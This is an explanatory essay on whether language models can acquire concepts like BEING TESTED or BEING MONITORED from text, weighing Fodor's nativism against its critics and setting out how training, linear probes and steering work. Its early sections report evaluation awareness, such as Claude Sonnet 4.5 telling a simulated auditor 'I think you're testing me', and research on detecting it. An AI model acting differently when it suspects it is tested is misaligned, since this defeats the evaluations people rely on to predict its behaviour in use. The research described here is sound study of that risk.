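# Can language models acquire concepts about their own situation from training text alone?

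## What situational concepts are and how language models are trained

A situational concept is a concept of the circumstances a system is in, such as being tested, monitored or trained, or being in ordinary use, which developers call deployment. People use such concepts all the time, for instance when a driver notices a speed camera. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, also produce sentences that seem to express them. Researchers use the term *evaluation awareness* when a model represents, says or acts on the possibility that someone is evaluating it. These models get most of what they know from text, and it is unclear whether text is enough for concepts of this kind. This is partly an old question in the philosophy of mind about where concepts come from, and partly a question that experiments can address. It also matters in practice because developers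 test models before release, and a test predicts behaviour in use only if the model does not act differently because it is being tested.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published in September 2025, describes a case in which the model recognized that it was being tested. An automated auditing program played a user to find out whether the model would flatter the user's political views. The simulated user stated a strong opinion, the model answered with some nuance, and the user immediately switched to the opposite view. The third time this happened, the model objected that real people do not change their minds this way and wrote, "I think you're testing me". It then guessed at the purpose, suggesting for example that the user wanted to see whether it would validate anything at all. Anthropic describes the test as somewhat clumsy, so it was not hard to recognize. In 2026, Anthropic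 reported that its later Claude Sonnet 5 made such remarks significantly more often than earlier models.

To write that sentence aptly, a model must have learned something about how real users behave, or this user would not have stood out. It must also have learned that a speaker can have an aim other than the one they show, and that the aim can be to find out something about the listener. To use the word "me", it had to put itself in the listener's place. The sentence required little knowledge of laboratories. Anthropic notes that the model often remarked on a test of some sort, as it might with an adversarial user, without identifying a formal safety evaluation. A more deflationary account is that sentences like "are you testing me?" tend to follow dialogues like this one in novels and forum threads, and the model continued the pattern.

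### The parts of BEING MONITORED and BEING TESTED

Philosophers write the names of concepts in capitals to distinguish them from words. BEING MONITORED plausibly involves oneself as the target, an agent who watches or who set up a device to watch, some perception or recording of what one does, and a purpose such as preventing theft. Monitoring may lead to a judgement, but it often doesn't, since nobody reviews most security video.

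Judgement matters more in BEING TESTED. Someone arranges a situation or picks a question to learn what the target will do, and uses the result for a mark, a score or a decision about release. The watching can come later, as when an examiner reads the papers a week after the exam. BEING TRAINED differs again because training changes the system, whereas a test gives someone a verdict about it. That difference is hard for the system itself to detect. When Anthropic reviewed Sonnet 4.5's behaviour in the later stages of training, it found remarks much like the one above. They generally implied that the model was being evaluated, although it was being trained.

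Some work on models already scores such parts separately. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, distinguish remarks that a prompt looks like a test question from remarks that someone intends to evaluate the model. A prompt can be a test question without anyone intending to evaluate the model, as when a student pastes a multiple-choice question into a chatbot for help with homework. The grading rubric in *Value Leakage* (2026) counts reasoning about why a test exists as a deeper form of awareness than the observation that a setting seems artificial.

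Whether anyone needs these parts to have the concept is in dispute. If BEING TESTED is a compound of AGENT, PURPOSE, JUDGEMENT and SELF, then learning it means combining those parts, and the hard question is how a learner gets them. But it might be a *primitive concept*, one not built out of other concepts in the same mind. Jerry Fodor, the philosopher best known for arguing that no concept can be learned, held that most concepts expressed by a single word are primitive. Or the concept might work by resemblance to familiar cases such as exams, auditions and driving tests, with no fixed list of conditions. A script that scores ten thousand answers overnight, unattended, is surely a test, yet it is hard to identify an agent who is watching. So the parts listed above are a guide to what a learner might need, and an opponent can reject any of them.

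### Three grades of having a situational concept

A system may know what tests are and fail to notice one. It may also notice one and fail to connect it with itself. It helps to have a name for each achievement:

- *Descriptive knowledge* is knowing what a test is: who runs it, how, and what depends on it.
- *Recognition* is telling tests from other cases as they come up, including cases that involve somebody else.
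- *First-person application* is taking oneself to be in a test.

The grades follow a definition of situational awareness from *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023). Situational awareness is a broader notion, which *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes as a model's ability to understand its own nature and context. Under the 2023 definition, a model is situationally aware if it knows in technical detail how developers build and test models of its kind, can recognise which stage of that process it is in, and holds both as *self-locating* knowledge, meaning knowledge about itself.

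To explain the last condition, Berglund and colleagues borrow an example from analytic philosophy. Brad Pitt wakes up with total amnesia and reads a newspaper story about the actor Brad Pitt. He now knows facts about Brad Pitt but does not know that he is Brad Pitt, so if the story mentions that the actor must take a daily medicine for a serious condition, he will not go looking for it. A language model could likewise have read about safety tests without knowing that what it read applies to itself. Berglund and colleagues thought that pretrained models at the level of GPT-3, a system from 2020, had at best weak situational awareness and did not know that they were language models. This was their opinion, not a measurement, and those models are now very old.

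*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a simple example of first-person application, in which a prompt says to reply in German if you are an AI and in English if you are not. A model that replies in German has acted on the instruction that applies to it. This is evidence of first-person application, but it is limited, because being an AI is a permanent fact that a developer can teach a model to state. A model is only sometimes in a test, so it can't rely on a memorised sentence to recognise one and has to apply the concept each time.

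Recognition and first-person application are easy to confuse because both can produce the words "this is an evaluation". One can also change without the other. In results that Anthropic reproduces, the UK AI Security Institute found that Sonnet 4.5 commented on tests unprompted more often than its predecessors did, but was no better than they were at sorting environments into tests and real use when asked. Correct suspicion can also rest on poor grounds. Sonnet 4.5 rightly judged a rather cartoonish scenario about collusion between AI agents to be suspect, but partly because the scenario made it an autonomous agent, which is common in its ordinary use.

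### How developers train a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called *weights*. It takes in a sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, it picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

*Pretraining*, the first and longest stage, adjusts the weights so that the model predicts existing text better. Suppose a document contains "the examiner marked the paper", and after "the examiner marked the" the model gives "paper" a probability of 0.2. The penalty, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, about 1.6. At a probability of 0.8, it would be about 0.2. The training procedure adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. It gives the model no separate explanation of what an examiner is.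 As Berglund and colleagues point out, the training text includes papers, code and social media posts about how people train and test language models, but the objective rewards predicting these documents, not making true statements about the model being trained.

Most companies reveal little about their training data. The Allen Institute for AI and partner universities, however, released the data and intermediate versions from every training stage of their Olmo 3 family of models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages, academic PDFs and code. Next-token prediction continued in a shorter "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens, and then in a stage on long documents. Sources that the team labels synthetic make up roughly 57 per cent of the midtraining data. Much of this is text that other models wrote or rewrote,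 including example instructions with answers and "thinking traces", the step-by-step reasoning that some models write before they answer. So the released model, usually called a "base model" but more precisely a *pretrained-only model*, had already been trained on a good deal of chatbot output before any of the later stages.

Those later stages go by the name of *post-training*, and they turn a text predictor into an assistant.

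*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to predict example answers to prompts. This is still next-token prediction, but on text that someone selected as an example of good conduct. The smaller of Olmo 3's two reasoning models was trained on about 2.3 million examples, and many of the answers came from two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Ettinger and colleagues partly chose what Olmo would learn to say about itself by including 290 "Olmo Identity Prompts" and filtering out examples that mention other developers.

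*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the model's starting probabilities. The answers need not come from the model being trained. For Olmo's reasoning version, the chosen answers came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, a far smaller model. Further fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone made Olmo worse, whereas training on them paired with the rejected answers made it better, so the contrast itself carries information.

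In *reinforcement learning* the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. In Olmo's training, a checker for mathematics gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, while another model graded open-ended chat on a scale from 0 to 1. The update depends on how each answer compares with the model's other attempts at the same problem. If four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely, with equal weight on each. If all four score the same, there is nothing to learn from the comparison, so the procedure drops the group. This is the only stage at which the model's own writing affects its training, and it looks a lot like a long series of tests.

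### Three readings of "text alone"

Given these stages, "learned from text alone" can mean at least three things. In the strictest sense, the model has learned only from documents that people wrote. In a middle sense, it has learned only by predicting text, which can come from any source, including example answers by other models. In the loosest sense, it can have learned from any training except reward on its own outputs.

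| Stage in Olmo 3 | Human documents only | Any text to predict | All but reward on own outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | mostly | yes | yes |
| Midtraining | less than half | yes | yes |
| Supervised fine-tuning | no | yes | yes |
| DPO | no | no | yes |
| Reinforcement learning | no | no | no |

DPO falls outside the middle reading because it trains the model to avoid some text as well as to predict some. It can even fall outside the loosest reading, since a developer who collects a model's own answers and has a judge pick the better ones is effectively rewarding the model's outputs. The strictest reading is the most interesting for the philosophy of concepts, but it is the hardest to satisfy in practice because any recent crawl of the web probably contains chatbot output.

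Whether a finding counts as evidence depends on the reading. If a model learns a concept from example answers in which another chatbot says "this appears to be a test", that supports a yes under the middle reading but not under the strictest. Sonnet 4.5's remark to the simulated user cannot settle the question under any reading, because the model had also been through reinforcement learning. Anthropic says it does not fully know where such remarks came from, though it expects that they are connected to an expansion of its harmlessness training.

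### Probes, AUROC and steering

Evidence about a model can come from what it writes or from its *activations*, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing a text, typically several thousand per token. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that uses these numbers to tell one category from another.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) use a simple method from earlier work to compute a direction from a model's activations. They start with 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair resembles "You are talking to a real user:" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". At a given layer, they subtract the activations for the evaluator prompt from those for the user prompt, average the 16 differences, and scale the result to length one to get the direction. A new prompt's score is how far its activations lie along that direction.

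Suppose each prompt is represented by two numbers instead of several thousand, and that the user prompts average (3, 1) and the evaluator prompts (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), so the direction is (1, 0), and the score of any new prompt is just its first number. Two ordinary chats score 2.5 and 1.2, and two test items score 1.5 and 0.5. *AUROC* measures how well such scores separate the groups by giving the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. If chats are the positive cases, the chat scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the order is reversed, so the scores may still distinguish the groups.

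A high AUROC shows that the activations carry some difference between the two sets of prompts. Which difference is another matter. Heidari and colleagues took their ordinary prompts from logs of real conversations and their test prompts from published benchmarks, including school mathematics problems, and these differ in topic and style as well as in purpose. A control with a random direction, which they also ran, rules out the possibility that any direction would do as well. It cannot rule out that the probe is picking up style, and *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) argues that standard probes do not reliably separate the two. There is also the question of the individual case. Donnelly and colleagues found that probes do not reliably show whether a model recognised a particular prompt as a test, and in Heidari and colleagues' experiments the probe's score barely predicted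 whether the model would mention a test. (Such explicit statements, in a model's reasoning or its answer, are *verbalised evaluation awareness*.)

In *steering*, the experimenter adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes, and checks whether the output changes. In the toy example, subtracting 2 from the first number of a chat at (2.5, 4) moves it to (0.5, 4), which the probe scores like a test item. If the model then talks about tests more often, activity along that direction can influence what it says. A probe alone never provides this causal evidence. But steering does not show that the model uses the direction without intervention, or that the direction represents "I am being tested" rather than evaluation as a topic. Strong steering can also break the model. At some settings, one of the models that Heidari and colleagues steered returned empty answers.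 Fair comparisons therefore use moderate strengths and include a random direction of the same size.

### Where the positions part

*Concept nativism* is the view that some concepts are innate. Radical nativists hold that nearly all concepts are innate, perhaps including BEING TESTED, and that experience at most triggers them. Moderate nativists hold that only a core is innate, usually including AGENT, GOAL and PERCEPTION, and that learners can build the rest. For a language model, an innate concept would have to be present before training starts, in the network's design, random initial weights and learning procedure. Both kinds of nativist must therefore either say whether anything in that starting point could serve as an innate concept or deny that the model has the concept at all.

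*Concept empiricism* holds that general learning mechanisms acquire concepts from experience, starting with few or no innate concepts. An empiricist can still doubt that text is the right sort of experience. Sceptics about learning meaning from text think that a model that knows only how words relate to other words does not grasp what the words are about, however well it predicts them. Many of these sceptics are empiricists about human beings.

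On a fourth view, text can teach a model what tests are, and perhaps how to spot them, but it does not teach the model to go from "models are tested" to "I am being tested". Defenders of this view can stay neutral on innateness. They reject the claim that a model with enough descriptive knowledge will also apply it to itself. Models trained only to predict text provide better evidence on that claim than remarks by finished chatbots do.

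## The argument that no concept can be learned, and its critics

If Fodor's argument against concept learning works, no person or other system can learn a new primitive concept from text or any other kind of experience. A language model that has BEING TESTED as a primitive would then either have had it before training or have acquired it in some way that does not count as learning. Few people accept this conclusion, but critics disagree about where the argument goes wrong, and their answers have different consequences for neural networks.

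### The argument in steps

Cain (2013), in *Learning, Concept Acquisition and Psychological Essentialism*, sets out the classic version roughly as follows:

1. To learn a concept C is to frame and confirm a hypothesis of the form "something is a C if and only if it is an F".
2. To frame the hypothesis, the learner must already be able to represent F.
3. If C is a compound, the learner can represent F with simpler concepts.
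4. If C is primitive, the learner can represent F only with C itself.
5. So nobody can learn a primitive concept.
6. Philosophers and linguists have failed to define the concepts that single words express, so most of these concepts are probably primitive.
7. So people do not learn most of the concepts that single words express.

Fodor needs one more premise to get from "not learned" to "innate". Laurence and Margolis (2002), in *Radical Concept Nativism*, supply the premise that every concept is either learned or innate, leaving aside miracles and futuristic science.

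The hypothesis-testing premise is modeled on a type of laboratory experiment. An experimenter shows a volunteer some cards and asks which of them are "flurg". The volunteer guesses the cards with circles, hears that a red circle is not flurg, and eventually settles on the green cards. Psychologists call this concept learning. But she needs the concept GREEN to think of the right hypothesis and to notice which cards support it. She finds out only that "flurg" applies to green things. Fodor called this *belief fixation*, meaning that she settles a belief using concepts she already has.

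Fodor thought all concept learning works like this because he took learning a concept to require evidence about what it applies to. Experience with cows, for example, is evidence about what COW applies to. Somebody might acquire a concept from brain surgery, a pill or a bump on the head, but that would not be learning, because none of these provides such evidence. Fodor knew of only one process in which experience serves as evidence, which is forming hypotheses and checking them.

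### Three versions, from 1975 to 2008

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor mainly argued that people think in an internal, language-like code. He also argued that nobody can learn a language with more *expressive power* than one they already know, where expressive power is the range of things a system can represent at all. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, compare this to programming, where nothing you write in Python lets Python express something it could not express before. Fodor left it unclear whether combining known concepts into a new one counts as learning, and he did not yet claim that most concepts are innate.

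Fodor made that claim in "The Present Status of the Innateness Controversy" (1981). He pointed out that empiricists and nativists both need some unlearned primitives, so they disagree about how many there are. He argued that nearly every word-sized concept is one, and illustrated this with failed definitions of the verb "paint". "Cover with paint" is too broad, because an exploding paint factory covers bystanders with paint but does not paint them. Requiring an agent still wrongly includes someone who kicks a bucket over their own shoes. Requiring an intention still wrongly includes Michelangelo, who intentionally covered the Sistine ceiling with paint but was painting a picture on it, not painting the ceiling. Requiring that covering the surface be the main intention would mean that he was painting his brush every time he dipped it. Laurence and Margolis suspect that some of these descriptions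 only sound odd and are not false, so the case against definitions may be weaker than it looks.

Fodor also rejected the idea that a concept consists of a *prototype*, a summary of what its instances are typically like, because prototypes often don't combine the way concepts do. The typical pet is a dog or a cat and the typical fish is something like a trout, but knowing this doesn't help us work out that the typical pet fish is a goldfish.

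The argument implies that people have a very large stock of innate concepts. Laurence and Margolis estimate at least 60,000 for an ordinary adult vocabulary, and many more if words that nobody has coined yet are included. But an innate concept need not be usable at birth. *50,000 Innate Concepts* explains that some become available only when a specific experience *triggers* them. Fodor calls triggering "brute-causal", meaning that the experience activates the concept without being evidence for anything. In principle, the trigger could be unrelated to the concept, so someone could acquire SATURN on first seeing a swan. Fodor admitted at the end of the 1981 paper that he was "not convinced" himself.

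In *LOT 2* (2008), Fodor decided that he had been too cautious. To learn GREEN OR TRIANGULAR by testing hypotheses, you have to consider the hypothesis that the relevant things are green or triangular, and anyone who can think that already has the concept. He concluded that compound concepts are as unlearnable as primitive ones, so the argument no longer needs the claim that most concepts lack parts.

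But Fodor also stopped inferring that unlearned concepts are innate. He now proposed that people learn a stereotype, a statistical summary of their experience, and that the brain then produces the concept by a process that psychology cannot explain. In *Learning Matters*, Margolis and Laurence (2011) object that this position is unstable. If learning a stereotype requires testing hypotheses about it, Fodor's own argument makes stereotypes unlearnable too. If it doesn't, people might learn concepts in the same way. Anyone who claims that BEING TESTED is innate has to rely on the 1981 version, which still has defenders. *Fodor and the Innateness of All Basic Concepts* (2017), for example, defends triggering over construction by trial and error.

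### BEING MONITORED, with parts and without

A new shop assistant who has never heard the word "monitored" could work out from examples when it applies to her. Her colleagues tell her that the camera recording the till monitors her. She guesses that the word means having a device pointed at her, but they say that the barcode scanner doesn't monitor her and that the manager who watches her serve does. She then guesses that it means someone can see her, but the customers in the queue see her all day without monitoring her. Her third guess, "someone perceives or records what I do in order to check on it", fits every case. She frames all three guesses with concepts like SOMEONE, PERCEIVE, PURPOSE and ME, and never needs the concept BEING MONITORED.

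On the 1981 version of the argument, the learner may well have learned a concept, provided the rest of her thinking could not use the compound until the evidence confirmed it. On the 2008 version she did not, because her last guess already involved thinking of being perceived for the purpose of checking. If that is what BEING MONITORED is, she had the concept as soon as she made the guess. Neither version explains where PERCEIVE and PURPOSE came from. Unless they are compounds of simpler concepts, she did not learn them.

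Now suppose the concept has no parts. One could argue for this by looking for counterexamples to the definition, as Fodor did with "paint". A driving examiner perceives what the candidate does in order to check on it, but "monitoring" seems the wrong word for a test. A hospital device monitors a sleeping patient even though the patient isn't doing anything. Adding clauses might eventually produce a definition that survives, but the record with other words is not encouraging. If no definition works, the only correct hypothesis left is that "monitored" applies to her when she is being monitored, and she can't entertain that without already having the concept. On Fodor's 1981 view, she had it before she took the job. The camera may have triggered it, and her colleagues taught her which English word goes with it.

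### Can anyone learn a concept that has no parts?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that evolution could not have anticipated carburettors and bureaucrats, or presumably security cameras. Laurence and Margolis consider this a weak reply because it gives a reason to disbelieve the argument's conclusion without finding the mistake in the argument. Sterelny comes closer to finding it in *Fodor's nativism*. He agrees with Fodor that people mostly do not acquire concepts by confirming definitions, but denies that triggering is the only alternative, because the experience that leads to a concept is not arbitrary and the mind processes it.

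Margolis and Laurence develop this into a detailed response. They answer the 2008 version of the argument with the example of a dancer who missed a class and learns a dance with eight moves by watching her classmates. She builds a representation of the sequence, then finds and corrects errors in it. She notices the one move she had left out and is confident that this was the last gap. She puts the whole sequence together in her mind only after that. She had all the evidence before she had the complete concept, so she did not need the concept to evaluate the evidence.

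The critics also deny that learning always involves hypotheses. A logic student can learn VALID ARGUMENT by hearing that in a valid argument, if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The student only has to understand this sentence, not propose and test rival meanings. Similarly, no living person has been to purgatory, so people learn PURGATORY from books, stories and sermons. That is about as close as humans come to learning a concept from text alone. However, the logic student builds the new concept from ones the student already has, such as TRUE and CONCLUSION. Text can extend a stock of concepts in this way, but that doesn't explain how a language model gets its first ones.

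For concepts without parts, Laurence and Margolis suggest starting instead with what it takes to have a concept, and then asking whether a learner could get into that state. They illustrate this with Fodor's own theory of content, on which the concept DOG is about dogs because dogs reliably activate it and because errors depend on this link. A cat on a dark night activates DOG only because dogs do, while dogs would activate it even if cats never did. The theory doesn't require any particular belief about dogs, but something in the mind has to keep the link between dogs and DOG in place. Laurence and Margolis call this a *sustaining mechanism*.

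A child could acquire the concept DOG in a few steps. She sees a dog for the first time and introduces a new mental symbol for it. She stores information about the animal's shape, movements and markings with the symbol, and applies it to things that look similar. She also assumes that animals of a kind share some hidden essence, so she stops applying the symbol to a lifelike toy once she learns what is inside. The symbol now responds to dogs, and it responds to other things by mistake only because it is linked to dogs. She never formed a hypothesis about what DOG means.

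The experiments they cite suggest that children do have the required habits. When Barbara Landau and her colleagues taught three-year-olds a new noun for an object, the children accepted objects of the same shape as further examples 95 per cent of the time, and differently shaped ones 60 per cent of the time. A preference for shape and a belief in essences are probably innate, so Laurence and Margolis's account relies on some innate structure, but they deny that the concept DOG is innate.

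Fodor answered in 2008 that learning a theory about something can cause you to acquire the concept without *learning* it. He noted that the ancient Greeks could think about stars while believing that stars were holes in the heavens. Margolis and Laurence reply that Fodor needs to show that no such case counts as learning, and he shows at most that some don't. In the ordinary case, a child's mental symbol tracks dogs because of what she found out about them.

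Cain grants that people could learn a primitive concept in this way but doubts that children do, because a child would have to know which sort of essence matters. He imagines a planet without mammals where intelligent reptiles synthesise a liquid chemically identical to cow's milk. He thinks the liquid wouldn't be milk, because being milk depends on origin and function, not chemistry. A child couldn't learn this by examining a glass of milk.

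The problem seems worse for BEING MONITORED. Monitoring has no typical shape, and it depends on somebody's purpose, which the learner often cannot see. Laurence and Margolis expect other concepts to have other sustaining mechanisms, and they mention deferring to experts as one possibility. For monitoring, the mechanism might be knowledge about cameras, guards and log files, much of which a model could get from text. But on a causal theory like Fodor's, the symbol also has to respond to actual monitoring, and a model can read about monitoring without being monitored.

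### Carey's bootstrapping

The developmental psychologist Susan Carey describes a process, *bootstrapping*, by which children could acquire number concepts that go beyond anything innate. A child first learns to recite the list "one, two, three, four" without knowing what the words mean. She can also represent small sets of objects, independently of the words. She matches the first few words to sets of the right size, notices that each next word goes with one more object, and extends the pattern to words for sets larger than she could represent before.

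Fodor's argument applies to the step where the child extends the pattern. To conclude that each next word stands for one more, she must be able to frame that conclusion, so she apparently could already express the numbers. The philosopher Georges Rey makes a similar objection. As Rule and Piantadosi report it, he accepts that bootstrapping increases "functioning psychological expressive power", what the child can actually use in thought, but denies that it increases "semantic expressive power", what her system could express in principle. Carey replied that possessing a concept in Rey's sense is "unproblematic, but empty". Even the most extreme opponent of innate concepts agrees that anyone who comes to have a concept had the potential to develop it.

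Carey's reply seems right about the word "possession", but it does not explain how the child finds the right pattern. Rule and Piantadosi note that this depends on which analogies were available to the child, and Carey doesn't specify them. Bootstrapping looks like a promising model for learning from text, because the child learns how words relate to one another before she learns what they stand for. But the child also has sets of objects to connect the words to, and it is not obvious what would take their place for a model that has only read about monitoring.

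### Expressive power, hidden structure and degrees of possession

Most of these replies accept that a new primitive would increase a mind's expressive power and try to show how that could happen. Rule and Piantadosi deny that it would. They argue that human minds are already *Turing-universal*, meaning that with enough time and memory they could carry out any computation that any computer can. Their evidence is that people can learn and reason about systems that provably have this property, such as programming languages. If concepts are computations, such a mind can already express every concept, so learning one must consist in something other than gaining the power to express it.

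Real minds have limited memory, though, and this matters more than Fodor allowed. Suppose a mind can combine at most five symbols at once, so it can't form a concept that needs six. If it first groups three of those symbols under one new name and the other three under another, the concept needs only two symbols. The mind has then learned a concept that it couldn't form before.

Rule and Piantadosi also argue that concepts without conceptual parts can have other kinds of parts. A letter in a computer file is made of bits, not smaller letters. Similarly, people might be unable to define PAINT in words because its components are simple computations that have no names. This undermines the step from "nobody can define it" to "nobody can construct it". Margolis and Laurence quote the psychologist Steven Pinker, who compares the mind to a typewriter that will never produce a Hebrew character, however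 long you type. A dot-matrix printer has no such limit, because it builds its characters from dots.

As Rule and Piantadosi acknowledge, hidden structure does not answer the 2008 version, in which even compounds are unlearnable. For that they question whether a mind must either have a concept or lack it. They define

degree of possession of c = T(c) − R(c)

where T(c) is the total information needed to specify the concept c, and R(c) is the information that the learner still has to extract from its environment in order to represent it.

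Rule and Piantadosi explain the measure with word processors. The text of *The Hobbit* contains about 587,000 bits of information. An ordinary word processor can display it, but the typist has to supply almost all of those bits. A program with one button that prints the whole book needs almost no information from the user. A program with nineteen unlabelled buttons, one per chapter, falls in between. There are 19! possible orders, so the user has to supply log₂(19!), or about 57 bits, and the program supplies the rest. All three programs can display the same texts. For a program with one button for each of the 4,850 sentences, Rule and Piantadosi say the user has to supply 36,316 bits, but they seem to have used the natural logarithm. In bits the figure is about 52,400, so this program has 91 per cent of the information rather than the 94 per cent they state, though this doesn't affect their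 point.

Suppose that specifying the concept BEING MONITORED takes 20 bits (an invented number). A learner with no relevant knowledge needs all 20, so its degree of possession is 0. Another learner already thinks in terms of agents and purposes and has narrowed the options to eight equally likely candidates, so it needs only log₂(8) = 3 more bits and its degree of possession is 17. Each example that rules out half of the remaining candidates provides one bit, so three such examples are enough. On this account, what Fodor called mere belief fixation is a gradual way of acquiring the concept, because evidence that makes a hypothesis more probable reduces the information needed to select it.

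A nativist can complain that this changes the subject, since Fodor asked where the candidates came from, not how a learner chooses among them. That describes the disagreement fairly, but I would not count it as a point for nativism, because if a candidate takes all 20 bits to pick out, the learner has it only in Rey's sense. A bigger problem is that nobody knows how to calculate T(c) for an actual concept. Still, the measure helps make the 1981 view testable in principle, because if experience only triggers the concept BEING MONITORED, a learner should need very little information to get it.

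### What is fixed before a network is trained

A single unit in a neural network can illustrate Fodor's point about expressive power. Suppose the unit has two inputs. The first is 1 if a camera is recording and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if a guard is watching and 0 otherwise. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is greater than 1. If both weights are 0.6, it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If both weights are 1.2, it outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. Training can change the unit from one behaviour to the other. But no weights make it output 1 only when exactly one input is 1, because each weight would have to exceed 1, and then the unit would also output 1 when both inputs are 1. A designer has to add more units to get that function.

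The architecture of a language model likewise fixes the set of functions that its weights could compute. Rule and Piantadosi point out that learning in deep networks generally changes the weights, but only to values that were possible from the start. So if a trained model represents being tested, the weights that produce this representation were an available setting before training, and in this sense training makes nothing new expressible.

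A concept is not innate in any interesting sense just because some possible setting of the network's weights would produce it. Other settings produce networks that classify exams as a kind of cake, and a huge number produce gibberish. If being in this space of settings were enough, an untrained network would innately have all these "concepts", and we would learn nothing about it from the claim that it has BEING TESTED. Carey makes the same complaint about Rey. Alan Turing made a related point in 1950, in reply to the objection that a learning machine is paradoxical because fixed rules determine everything it does. He said that the rules that change in learning are less ambitious ones, "claiming only an ephemeral validity". In a language model, the weights change while the procedure for updating them stays fixed.

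Fodor's own distinction between learning and triggering gives a better test. Suppose a developer rewrote the training text so that examiners only kept candidates company and never judged anyone. A network trained on this text would represent examiners differently. If the text merely triggered a finished concept, one would expect the usual concept or none. The network's representation depends on the content of the text, a connection that is missing when a bump on the head triggers a concept.

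The circularity argument requires a learner to represent the correct hypothesis before confirming it, which training does not appear to do. Each setting of a network's weights can be described as a hypothesis, but the network has only one setting at a time. Training changes that setting in small steps and never tests the final one against the evidence in advance. Fodor could answer that such a process is brute causation, not learning. Margolis and Laurence offer three typical marks of learning that can be used in reply: the system changes in response to its environment, it has the function of changing in that way, and the content of the experience is related to the content of what is learned. Training clearly has the first two. Whether it has the third depends on whether the network's internal states have content at all, which sceptics about meaning learned from text dispute.

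Laurence and Margolis themselves warn that neural networks, which philosophers often call connectionist models, offer no special advantage in answering Fodor. A network that builds concepts out of small features may face the same objections as definitions and prototypes. This seems right. Training shows that a system can come to compute a function it did not compute before, but one still needs a theory of content to say when that function amounts to a concept.

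The information measure helps answer the narrower question of whether such a concept would be innate or learned. An untrained network's random weights carry no information about exams or cameras, so the network would need to get nearly all the information specific to testing from its training text. Training on that text lowers R(c), since afterwards a short prompt may be enough to activate the relevant representation. We cannot infer the initial R(c) from the trillions of tokens in a pretraining corpus, because R(c) counts the information a learner extracts, not the amount it encounters.

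So a network's fixed space of functions at most makes it possible for the network to learn the concept BEING TESTED. It doesn't guarantee even that, because the space can contain a function that training would practically never find. This is compatible with moderate nativism, the view that a learner that starts with AGENT and GOAL may need far less evidence than one that starts with random weights.

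## The case for innate concepts of agents, goals and perception

Most nativists today are moderates, who think that people start life with a limited stock of abstract representations and build their other concepts from these using experience and language. On this view, a child builds the concept BEING WATCHED from concepts like AGENT, SEE and ME, and she also needs PURPOSE to build BEING MONITORED. As far as anyone can tell, an untrained language model starts with no such stock.

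### How large is the starting stock?

In *Précis of What Babies Know*, Spelke (2024) argues that infants have at least six systems of *core knowledge*, which deal with places, objects, number, geometric form, agents and social beings. She describes these systems as falling between perception and belief. They work automatically and unconsciously from birth, as perception does, but like beliefs they represent things that nobody can see directly, such as what another person intends. Monkeys, rodents, birds and fish seem to share these systems, so Spelke thinks the systems evolved long ago.

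Two of the systems apply to people. The agent system represents beings that cause their own movements and pursue goals efficiently, guided by what they perceive. The social system represents beings that share experiences and form lasting bonds. Spelke thinks that young infants can apply either system to a movement but not both at once. At nine months, for example, babies smile at someone who copies their idle gestures but not at someone who copies what they do with objects. Infants start to combine the two systems towards the end of the first year, and language then makes such combinations much easier. If Spelke is right, a young infant can't yet have the concept BEING MONITORED, even though most of its parts are innate. The infant can respond to someone looking at her and can understand that people have aims, but she can't yet think that somebody is looking at her to find something out.

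Carey proposes fewer core systems than Spelke. According to Cain's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, she recognises three, for objects, agents with minds, and number, so she has one system for people where Spelke has two. But she also thinks that some innate concepts lie outside the core systems. One is CAUSE, which lets a child connect an agent with an object, as in the thought that a person made a ball move.

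In *Precis of the origin of concepts* (2011), Carey argues that a learner could not start with sensory features alone, because such features cannot express the meanings of words like "cause", "good" and "seven". "Monitor" looks like another example. A guard facing a screen has the same posture whether he is monitoring the shop or watching football. However, the argument only rules out *defining* these concepts in sensory terms. Like Pinker's dot-matrix printer, a learner might construct a concept from sensory input without having a definition.

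*The Building Blocks of Thought* (Laurence and Margolis, 2024) defends a broader view, called rationalism, which holds that many concepts in many domains are either innate or acquired through learning mechanisms that are themselves rationalist. It offers seven arguments meant to support this view jointly. In *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, a commentary on Spelke, Margolis and Laurence (2024) call her six systems "too confining". Innate structure could also include biases in what infants attend to or remember, particular motivations, and isolated representations that belong to no system.

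They also propose a better way to state the dispute. A learner's *acquisition base* is the psychological structure that it did not acquire by learning or any other psychological process, and from which it acquires all its concepts. Empiricists think the base consists mostly of sensory and motor representations and general-purpose learning mechanisms. Rationalists think it also includes abstract representations and mechanisms specialised for particular subjects. This definition avoids the awkward question of whether core representations are concepts. Some philosophers say a thinker must be able to combine a concept freely with all her others, and representations confined to separate core systems would fail that condition.

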